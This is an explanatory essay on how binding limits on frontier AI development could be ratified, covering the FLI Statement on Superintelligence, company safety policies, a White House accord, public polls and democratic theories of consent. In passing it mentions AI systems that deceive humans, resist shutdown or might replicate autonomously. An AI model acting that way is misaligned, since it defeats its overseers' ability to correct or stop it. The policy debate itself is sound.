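# How binding limits on AI development could be ratified, and what part the public could play

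## What ratifying an AI safety commitment means

Ratification is the formal act by which a body with the authority to make a commitment binding accepts one that others have drafted or signed. A parliament ratifies a treaty that diplomats negotiated, and in some countries voters ratify constitutional amendments that a parliament wrote. In AI policy, the word applies most naturally to frontier training limits, which are rules that forbid, cap or delay the training of the most capable AI models, often by limiting the computation a developer may use. Companies, officials and campaigners have written the existing proposals for such limits. No country appears to have put one to a national vote.

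One proposal does give the public a part. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that would outperform all humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and several companies have said they intend to build it. The signatories call for a prohibition on its development that would last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

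The second condition, public buy-in, has no defined electorate, procedure or threshold. "Public" could mean Americans, the citizens of every country with a frontier developer, or everyone alive. Buy-in could be shown by a vote, a survey or an absence of protest. A 51% result in an online panel and a two-thirds vote in every country would both meet the condition as worded, and nobody is responsible for certifying either.

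Critics objected to this vagueness at once. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose exchange with the signatories appears in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, argued that any concrete version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign. He said he would have kept quiet about a plain "never", but "until proven safe" troubled him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, answered that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of the prohibition but a weaker one of the conditions for lifting it, since somebody has to judge when they have been met. A commenter under the same post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever satisfied the two conditions. Without a threshold for buy-in, an opponent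 of superintelligence can always claim there is too little, while a company can cite its subscriber numbers as evidence that there is enough.

### Consulting, adopting, signing, ratifying

Much of the confusion about public approval comes from running four different acts together.

A government or company consults the public when it asks for opinions but keeps the decision for itself, as in polls, hearings and comment periods. An organisation adopts a policy when it sets a rule for its own conduct, by whatever procedure it likes. Two or more parties sign an agreement when their representatives put their names to a common text. In treaty practice, a signature usually records an intention to proceed to ratification, the later step in which a body with the legal power to do so gives consent to be bound.

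A country can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999 and the country has never ratified it. Collecting many signatures on a public statement does not amount to ratification either. By thezvi's count, the Statement on Superintelligence had 32,214 signatories soon after its launch, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former US National Security Advisor Susan Rice. They all signed as individuals, and their signatures did not place any developer or state under an obligation.

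### A test for "binding"

A commitment is binding if its maker cannot drop it unilaterally without legal consequences. Readers can check a real text against this definition by asking who can undo the commitment, by what procedure, and with what consequences.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out the safeguards that the company intends to have in place as its Claude models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing, but version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could make this change by publishing a new version, without the agreement of any legislature, regulator or electorate. The change brought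 bad press and some loss of trust, which may matter to a company. But a pledge to pause has to withstand competition, and the company under that pressure could rewrite the pledge itself. A law requiring companies to follow their published policies would increase the consequences of breaking a policy, but not necessarily of rewriting it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more signatures but scores little better. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to check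 its controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent board committee to receive the reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The comparison is odd, because countries typically reserve their most demanding approval procedures for constitutions, while seven people signed this text without a vote by Congress or the public. Any of the companies can stop complying on its own, and would face only embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly White House. Breaches could also be hard to detect, since the Accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. Nor does it limit frontier training, as its four layers concern only how a company monitors its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police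 yourselves." However, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

If Congress codified a cap on training, no company could remove the cap by itself, and a company that ignored it would risk whatever penalties the statute set. Repeal would take a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. But the statute would not bind Congress, which could always repeal it, and an administration that disliked the law could enforce it half-heartedly.

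A treaty goes further because the state takes on a duty towards other states. Leaving usually means giving formal notice under a withdrawal clause, and the main consequence is that the other parties may then consider themselves free as well. But withdrawing can be much easier than joining. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, yet President George W. Bush took the country out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. How much public ratification means therefore depends on who can withdraw as well as who votes to join.

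### Kinds of limit

What people would be ratifying also varies a good deal, and the differences affect how well a yes-or-no vote can work.

A computation cap limits how much arithmetic developers can use to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, offers a draft agreement as one way to carry out the prohibition in the Statement. The draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The cap is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the draft would forbid both runs.

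A numerical cap on training scale lets everyone see what they are approving, but a fixed cap gets looser in practice because better algorithms and data make a model trained at a given scale more capable each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore allow changes to the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and they favour requiring few parties to consent to a change. Ratifying such a cap means approving both today's figure and somebody's power to change it, and that power probably matters more over a decade.

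A temporary pause stops work until a date or an event. In March 2023, FLI called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a newer proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. The proposal would also ban superintelligence outright, so a single yes would approve both a pause and a permanent ban.

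A prohibition with lifting conditions, like the one in the Statement, has no end date and lasts until those conditions are met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". How severe the prohibition would be depends on when one expects superintelligence. If the sceptics are right that superintelligence is years away, thezvi argued, any reasonable version would barely affect AI development in the meantime. Scher and colleagues start from the view that superintelligence may be close and that ordinary frontier training is the route to it, so they derive a far more intrusive regime from the same wording.

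A commitment also needs an agreed definition of what it forbids. Hardin's press release refers to AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the context paragraph above the Statement uses "essentially all". A system could meet the first definition years before the second. The Sanders and Casar proposal is narrower still, covering programs that surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed an executive order that, according to Business Standard, gives the US government 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". The people who write that definition could decide much of what any later vote is about.

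### What each stakeholder can approve today

A stakeholder is anyone whose interests a decision seriously affects, whether or not they have a vote on it. AI development has many stakeholders, and some have far more power than others.

Developers have the most direct control, because their executives and boards adopt and amend safety policies, sign accords and decide when to start a training run. Shareholders elect directors, and in listed companies they can put proposals to a vote, though most such votes in the United States only advise the board, and founders sometimes hold enough voting shares to decide the outcome. Users agree to terms of service that the company wrote and can rewrite, so they influence it mainly by cancelling.

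Employees know more about the risks than almost anyone outside management, but they have no formal vote on what is done about them. In July 2026 employees made their case in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Staff who sign such a letter can ask their employers or a government to act, but their signatures commit neither. Individual warnings don't commit them either. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Statements like these can shift public opinion and perhaps embarrass a board, but only somebody with authority can impose a limit.

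Governments can do what the other groups cannot, but different branches hold different powers. A president can sign an accord or a treaty, but only a legislature can pass a statute, and in most democracies it must also approve major treaties. Citizens choose the people who hold these offices, but in the United States they cannot vote directly on a national AI limit because the Constitution provides for no federal referendum. Foreigners, children and future generations cannot even help choose the officeholders, although a decision in California or Beijing may affect them as much as anyone.

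### Public votes and bodies chosen by lot

An advisory referendum is a public vote whose result the authorities have no legal duty to follow. The United Kingdom's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union was advisory, and Parliament had to pass a separate act before the government could give notice of withdrawal, but few politicians felt free to ignore the result. An advisory referendum on AI might likewise be close to final politically, even though it would legally be only a consultation.

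In a binding referendum, voters themselves ratify the commitment, and the result has legal effect. Ireland's constitution, for example, changes only when voters approve the amendment. An earlier law must make the result binding, and someone must finish the text before the vote, since voters can only accept or reject it.

In a popular initiative, citizens set the agenda by drafting a proposal and collecting signatures to place it on the ballot. Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment with 100,000 signatures gathered in 18 months, and roughly half of the American states have some version of the initiative. The result may be binding or advisory, depending on local law. People who want an AI limit that their government opposes could use an initiative to bypass a legislature that refuses to act. A well-funded industry campaign could equally use one to put its own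 proposal to a vote.

Bodies chosen by lot replace the whole electorate with a small group that resembles it. The members of a citizens' assembly study a question over several meetings, hear experts and advocates, deliberate, and vote on recommendations. A deliberative poll is closer to a survey. Organisers question a random sample, give its members balanced information and time for discussion, then question them again to see what changed. Both are meant to show what people would think if they had time to look into a subject. Neither normally has binding authority, so they are usually held before a decision, to advise a parliament or the voters in a referendum.

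### The poll published with the Statement

FLI released a poll with its Statement, and Hardin's press release cites the poll as evidence that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in, the Statement's second condition. In effect, FLI was already using a survey to measure that condition, so the survey is worth examining closely.

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey for FLI, interviewing 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers expect a rapid transition to it once AI reaches expert level, possibly within weeks, and that proponents promise enormous benefits while critics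 warn of extreme risks.

Hardin's headline results are that 64% hold that superintelligence should not go ahead until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% support the status quo of unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who think superhuman AI should never be developed and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Transformer's publisher receives money from FLI. Almost half of the 64% therefore chose something stricter than the Statement, with no condition for lifting the ban. In Bryson Gillette's summary of the answer options, neither of these two mentions scientific consensus or public buy-in.

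The 5% were respondents who wanted development "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Bryson Gillette put 16% in a broader "bought in" group, which also includes people content with development through normal business processes, arguably the better description of the status quo. When Tegmark claims that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", he counts this additional 11% on his side, along with everyone who was ambivalent or unsure. However the responses are grouped, the poll shows far more caution than enthusiasm, but not near-unanimity.

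Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on their knowledge of what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% were "not bought in" on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. This is weaker evidence than it looks that informed people are warier, because the quiz included questions on whether AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who had heard the warnings were bound to do better on it.

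Pollsters returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026 with different questions. Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress survey on the Sanders and Casar proposal. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported a Public First poll for Politico on whether to pause AI development. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covered a new Bryson Gillette survey, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

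| Poll and where reported | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI until rules exist, and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 (The Blaze) | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to mitigate risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
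| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Two surveys in the same month found 68% and 48% support for something called a pause. Some of that gap may come from the samples, since likely voters differ from adults as a whole. Wording probably accounts for more, because Data for Progress described a specific proposal that ended with a regulator, while 22% of Public First's respondents said they did not know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AP-NORC figure of 64% for "too fast", which matches FLI's 64% only by coincidence, is therefore a poor guide to how many would vote for a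 prohibition.

Even a well-worded poll would not amount to ratification. Nobody has to act on the respondents' answers, and the respondents know it. They react to a pollster's short description, whereas a body that ratifies accepts a particular text, with its definitions, exemptions and exit clauses. They also answer before any campaign has tested their view. Scher and colleagues admit that their own agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and opponents would attack it on each of those points in a real referendum. Finally, nobody sets the rule for counting answers in advance, so FLI could combine two answers into 64% after the fact, and a company could just as easily combine others.

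Polls can still roughly indicate whether a limit would survive a vote and which version would do best. Using them to measure public buy-in is risky for the people who signed the Statement. If a survey is enough to show that the public has not bought in, a later survey, taken after a few good years and with a friendlier description of the technology, would be enough to show that it has.

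## Does the public have to consent to frontier AI development?

The Statement on Superintelligence demands public buy-in but, at one sentence long, leaves no room to explain why a company should need it. People who have tried to supply the reason mostly rely on some version of this argument:

1. Frontier AI development imposes a risk of grave harm on people who did not choose it.
2. People exposed to such a risk have a claim to a say in whether others may impose it.
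3. Company boards and existing regulators do not give them that say.
4. Development beyond some point therefore needs the public's approval.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Häggström compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, but Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a new model might endanger. The technology critic Tristan Harris made a similar complaint in a podcast quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), saying that "basically six people" are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses the companies of praising democracy while making such decisions without public consent.

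Others have asked that the public actually decide. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, says on a campaign page of the advocacy group ControlAI that superintelligence would first have to be safe, controllable and "actually desired by the public". In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes giving control over the pace to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and national governments.

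*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that advanced AI may change society so profoundly that the changes themselves require democratic consent. This argument would hold even if AI were perfectly safe. But it may be too broad, because the car and the internet also transformed society and nobody held a vote on either.

### What the companies have conceded

OpenAI has endorsed parts of the argument. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". They admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company hoped that "the institutions of the world" would eventually agree on the bounds. Altman went further in remarks quoted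 in *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly for AI* (2023), saying that people should not trust OpenAI if, years later, it had still not worked out how to start democratising control.

Setting bounds on how AI systems behave is a much smaller power than deciding whether anyone builds them. OpenAI kept the larger decision for itself. It said it was going ahead because it expected a much better world and thought that stopping superintelligence would be risky and require "something like a global surveillance regime". The company also suggested a collective agreement to cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities, but didn't say whether the public would vote on the cap.

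Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions about AI (CBS News). When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that society must have a say in how the technology is used.

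The journalist Garrison Lovely objects, in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, that a legitimate democratic process for something this transformative would start with whether to build it at all. He also points out that, on Amodei's timeline, the AI would exist before the public had a say in governing it. Amodei told CBS that he could accept some joint governance by elected governments but called it "the work of years", and he has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027.

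### How far experts disagree about the risk

Expert estimates of the chance that advanced AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity range from almost 0% to almost 100%. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* covers much of this range. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger is smaller than that of an asteroid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, assuming somebody achieves superintelligence, the median estimate was 5% over the next hundred years.

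Experts' estimates of the risk from AI vary considerably, which a median doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, once AI can outperform humans at every task. They also quote estimates of 20% from Bengio and, for a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization", 10–25% from Amodei. Hinton's estimate is 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

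These numbers are estimates, made without any record of past superintelligences to measure. Sceptics can also point to false alarms. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and it did no great damage. This is decent evidence that developers can overestimate a danger, but it has little bearing on the risk of extinction, which was never the worry about GPT-2.

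The argument for consent works even with a low estimate, though, as long as the risk is too large to ignore. Häggström concedes that nobody should care about a risk of one in 10³⁰, which is far smaller than the danger of crossing a street. At one in a million, simple multiplication gives 8,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, although he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Anyone who accepts LeCun's view can reject the argument at its first step, at least as it concerns extinction, but a chief executive who puts the risk at 10% or more cannot, because his own estimate implies that his decision concerns everyone.

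Developers have also gone ahead while admitting that they could not characterise the risk. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" judged that the model was probably not yet able to replicate autonomously and gather resources, and called for further research. Häggström compares this with a 1946 report by Manhattan Project physicists, which came after the first nuclear test. The physicists thought a nuclear explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but called further work "highly desirable".

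### Having a say without having a veto

Häggström concludes that the medical model of informed consent does not fit AI development, and he calls for collective consent through democratic institutions instead. A surgeon needs each patient's permission, and any patient may refuse. Under the same rule, any one of eight billion people could stop a training run. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who considered this problem for large projects in general. Almost nothing that affects many people could go ahead if everyone had a veto, but Hansson thinks it wrong to call an arrangement informed consent if people have no right to opt out.

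Governments already permit risks on that basis. Few people who live under a flight path have agreed to the risk of an airliner crashing on them. Regulators accept that risk but require designers of large airliners to show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is likely to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Vaccination policy sometimes goes further and requires people to take a small medical risk to protect others. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory smallpox vaccination rule against a man who had refused the vaccine. He had to pay a five-dollar fine but was not vaccinated by force.

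In both cases the risk to any one person is tiny, and most of the people exposed to it also benefit. Elected legislators passed a law that lets an authority decide how much risk is acceptable, and the authority can reverse its decision when the evidence changes. These precedents count against requiring OpenAI to get every individual's permission, but they don't support letting it decide alone, since Boeing doesn't get to choose the acceptable rate of crashes.

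They don't establish a right to a popular vote either. People who live near a proposed nuclear plant usually get a hearing and an elected government, and many would say that this gives them the say they are owed. To show that the public must also approve, the argument needs something more, probably the size of the possible loss and the fact that nobody could undo it. Häggström wants elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and an electorate that understands it, a standard that very few policies of any kind have met.

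### Whether elected governments already speak for the public

Companies are poorly placed to speak for the people they expose to risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is right about the dangers of a commercial race but points out that his company, Anthropic, is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A board might manage that conflict of interest well, but it would still have no authority from anyone outside the company. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) uses the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on what users may post, to argue that good procedure can make the use of power less arbitrary but cannot justify the company's holding that power.

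Experiments in consulting the public have the same limitation. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, once convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution that guides Anthropic's Claude models. Obsolete calls such exercises "market research" because the company decides what to do with the answers, and it asks people how they would adjust the system but not whether it should exist. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because of low turnout (Frazier, 2026, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*).

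The obvious reply is that the public already has representatives, and Congress could cap frontier training. Some members want to. Common Dreams quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari's call to pause advanced AI development "with urgency" and ban superintelligence. No majority has joined them, which may simply be how representative government turns down a proposal. The executive has been more explicit. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump argued that "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected a slowdown proposed by Amodei, who holds no elected office.

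Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) adds that the American founders deliberately filtered public opinion through representatives, and that markets give people another kind of vote, since companies must build what customers want. The market argument is weak here. Customers can reward a useful product, but cancelling a subscription doesn't lower their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and people who never subscribed face the same risk.

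The point about representatives is much stronger, at least within one country. It suggests that the American public has a channel for consent and that those who want a limit have so far failed to get one through it. Frazier doubts that this channel works, arguing that a large share of the population would reflexively challenge whatever Congress decided and that legislation lags well behind the technology. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but that in one survey they trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry. Still, people who distrust Congress have to obey its laws.

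A harder problem for the reply is that voters choose a president or a senator on dozens of issues at once. A voter who backed Trump over immigration or prices gave him the legal power to reject a slowdown, but can hardly be said to have approved a 10% risk of extinction. This is a reason to ask voters about AI separately, but it does not prove that governments lack the authority to decide in the meantime. American elections also don't represent voters in Kenya or India.

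### Expertise and values

Townhall objects mainly that voters would decide badly. It argues that most people cannot picture a technology that does not yet exist, that fear tends to outweigh everything else, and that a society voting on every advance would soon stop advancing. The article cites the line often attributed to Henry Ford, that customers would have asked for faster horses.

Almost nobody proposes a vote on every advance, but the rest of the objection is fair. Few voters could judge whether a safety test is sound, or whether a cap on computation would slow the work that matters. But technical training gives little help in deciding how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for what AI might bring. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes that AI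 would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't name his figure but says that it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. An expert might tell voters that the risk is 2%, but whether that is acceptable depends on how someone weighs cures, wealth and curiosity against the lives of their children, and a machine-learning researcher has no special authority on that.

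Häggström also warns that someone who accepts a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and for rival companies' models. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all would fall below 50% at the thirty-fifth release. Any ballot would have to take this into account, because voters who approved a standard for each release might be approving a total risk that almost none of them wanted.

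Facts and values are harder to separate than this reply implies. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by orders of magnitude, so voters must decide whom to believe before they can compare the risk with the limit they would accept. Leaving the matter to experts would not avoid that choice, because somebody would still have to pick between LeCun's committee and Yudkowsky's. The disagreement may be a reason to give voters time and balanced evidence before they answer, but it is a weak reason to leave the answer to company executives, who are no better qualified to choose on everyone's behalf.

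### Who counts as the public

Suppose Congress prepares a cap on frontier training and everyone agrees that the public must approve it. Someone then has to say who counts as the public. Political theorists have two main answers.

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defended a demanding version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He pointed out that who is actually affected often depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can use that test to decide in advance who should vote. He proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and accepted that this would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Where a world vote is impossible, he considered second-best arrangements, such as making a country compensate the outsiders it harms.

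Robert Nozick had already given a well-known counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her choice matters enormously to all of them, but none of them gets a vote on whom she marries. A defender can answer that only some interests count, such as the interest in staying alive. That would greatly shrink the electorate for most decisions, but not for one that might end in extinction, because everyone has an interest in staying alive.

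Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound by a rule should have a say in it. This fits ordinary democratic practice better, though not perfectly, since foreign residents must obey laws they cannot vote on. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), Arash Abizadeh extended the principle to people outside the state. He argued that a state's border controls coerce outsiders as well as citizens, so the state owes outsiders a democratic justification too. David Miller replied that closing a border usually prevents people from doing one thing and leaves them other options, which is not coercion. The same dispute applies to AI, because an American cap would probably come with controls on the chips that foreign developers can buy.

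| Rule for choosing voters | A US law that caps frontier training | A US decision to leave it uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship, as now | US citizens | US citizens |
| All-affected, in Goodin's version | Nearly everyone alive | Nearly everyone alive |
| All-subjected, read narrowly | US residents, and foreign developers under US jurisdiction | No clear electorate, since no new rule binds anyone |
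| All-subjected, in Abizadeh's version | As above, plus foreigners whom chip controls coerce | No clear electorate, for the same reason |

The last column shows a problem for the all-subjected principle. Suppose the United States lets a company run a project that risks every life on Earth. It has imposed no rule on a farmer in Kenya, so on this principle it owes her no vote. But if it bans the project and restricts chip sales, it may owe a vote to a developer in Nairobi. One possible answer is to treat AI itself as a form of rule. Abiri argues that AI systems already govern, for example by ranking speech and filtering job applicants. On that view, people subjected to a company's model have a claim to authorise its power, wherever they live. But this covers only people who live under a working system, so it doesn't address the farmer's objection that the project might kill her.

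A vote cannot settle which principle is right. Before holding a vote on whether Canadians should have a say in an American cap, someone would have to decide whether Canadians could take part in it. Either decision would assume an answer to the question being voted on, and holding another vote to decide who takes part would raise the same problem. Frederick Whelan described this difficulty in 1983, and theorists call it the boundary problem.

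Countries inherit their electorates from wars, treaties and accidents, and sometimes later agree to enlarge them. A similar approach could work for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a project led by several democratic governments would face fewer doubts about its legitimacy than a purely national one. Such a project would still leave out most of the world. Alberto reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" and that the *Global Times* called it an attempt to exclude China from the global governance of AI. A decision made by an imperfect electorate can still be legitimate enough to act on, as the decisions of existing states are every day, but no one could honestly say that humanity had consented to it.

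### A world vote on a gamble

Suppose all these problems were solved. Every person on Earth can vote, and everyone believes the same forecast, that a certain AI system, if built, has a 90% chance of curing nearly every disease and making everyone rich, and a 10% chance of killing everybody. The vote is 60% for building it and 40% against.

The yes voters need not have been reckless, because the same odds put more years at stake for some voters than for others. If they counted only their own lifespans, a thirty-year-old who expects fifty more years would break even if success added about five and a half years to her life. An eighty-five-year-old who expects five more would break even at less than seven months. Someone with a terminal illness has almost nothing to lose, unless they care about the people they will leave behind, as most do.

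If all eight billion people voted on frontier AI development and 60% approved, 4.8 billion would have said yes and 3.2 billion would have said no. Most people would think the 4.8 billion are entitled to risk their own lives, but if the gamble fails, the people who refused it die as well.

Democracy requires majorities to impose decisions on minorities, and the usual defence is that the losers keep their basic rights and can try again at the next election. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes the related point, about AI systems already in use, that democratic legitimacy depends partly on people's ability to revoke their consent. After human extinction, nobody could revoke their consent, and the majority could not apologise or pay damages.

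So the 60% vote would probably not entitle anyone to build the system. It would be an improvement on the present, because the builders would not be acting purely on their own authority. But a majority can authorise only what it already had the right to decide. If 60% of humanity voted to kill one in ten of the others in exchange for medical cures, few people would think that the vote made it acceptable. The gamble is not as bad as that, because the yes voters share the danger, but the other 40% still have not consented to it.

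Whether a majority can consent for everyone depends more on the size of the risk than on the size of the majority. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, most people would let 60% decide, much as they let legislatures set rules for aircraft. If it were 10%, even a 90% yes vote would put 800 million people in mortal danger against their will. Requiring unanimity would again give every individual a veto.

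### The harm that a limit does

Now suppose 60% vote no. The 3.2 billion people who wanted the cures do not get them, and some will die waiting. They did not consent to the limit. If people should have a say in what exposes them to grave harm, then a limit seems to need public consent as much as development does.

This symmetry objection is a serious one, because someone can oppose a long pause out of concern for human life. About 60 million people die each year, and the comparison here rests on the very generous assumption that a successful system would prevent all of those deaths. A 10% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, as many as would occur in about thirteen years of waiting. Waiting would therefore lead to fewer expected deaths than building now if a five-year pause removed the risk, but to more if making the system safe took thirty years. With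 Aaronson's 2%, the break-even point falls to less than three years. The calculation assumes that waiting makes the system safer, and it leaves out future generations, whose inclusion would heavily favour caution.

Limits on AI could cause harms other than delay. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, admit that their proposed agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it would open fewer than the current course. New Humanist warns that fear leads democracies to adopt emergency powers. The Blaze warns that an international regime would let foreign officials restrict what Americans may build and say, and that large companies would bear the costs of compliance more easily than new competitors. Because a limit binds people directly, the all-subjected principle gives them a claim to a say in it even if it causes no deaths.

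Although it is the disease that kills the patient, a government that forbids companies to develop a cure seems to do something worse than failing to save them, much like a person who holds back a lifeguard. But the comparison leaves out the risk to others, since this lifeguard's rescue would have a one-in-ten chance of drowning everyone on the beach. People ordinarily have a stronger claim not to be put in mortal danger by others than to be rescued in a way that endangers everybody else. The harms of delay therefore count, and they may justify compensation or exemptions for medical research, but they do not give the sick a right to risk the lives of the healthy.

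### Which option is the default

If AI development and a limit on it both need public consent, the default can decide the outcome, because it is what goes ahead when neither gets that consent.

In Public First's poll for Politico, 48% supported a pause in AI development and 31% supported continuing. If these answers were votes, and changing the default required the support of more than half of everyone asked, neither side would have enough votes to change it. The same answers would therefore let companies carry on if development were the default, and make them stop if a pause were the default.

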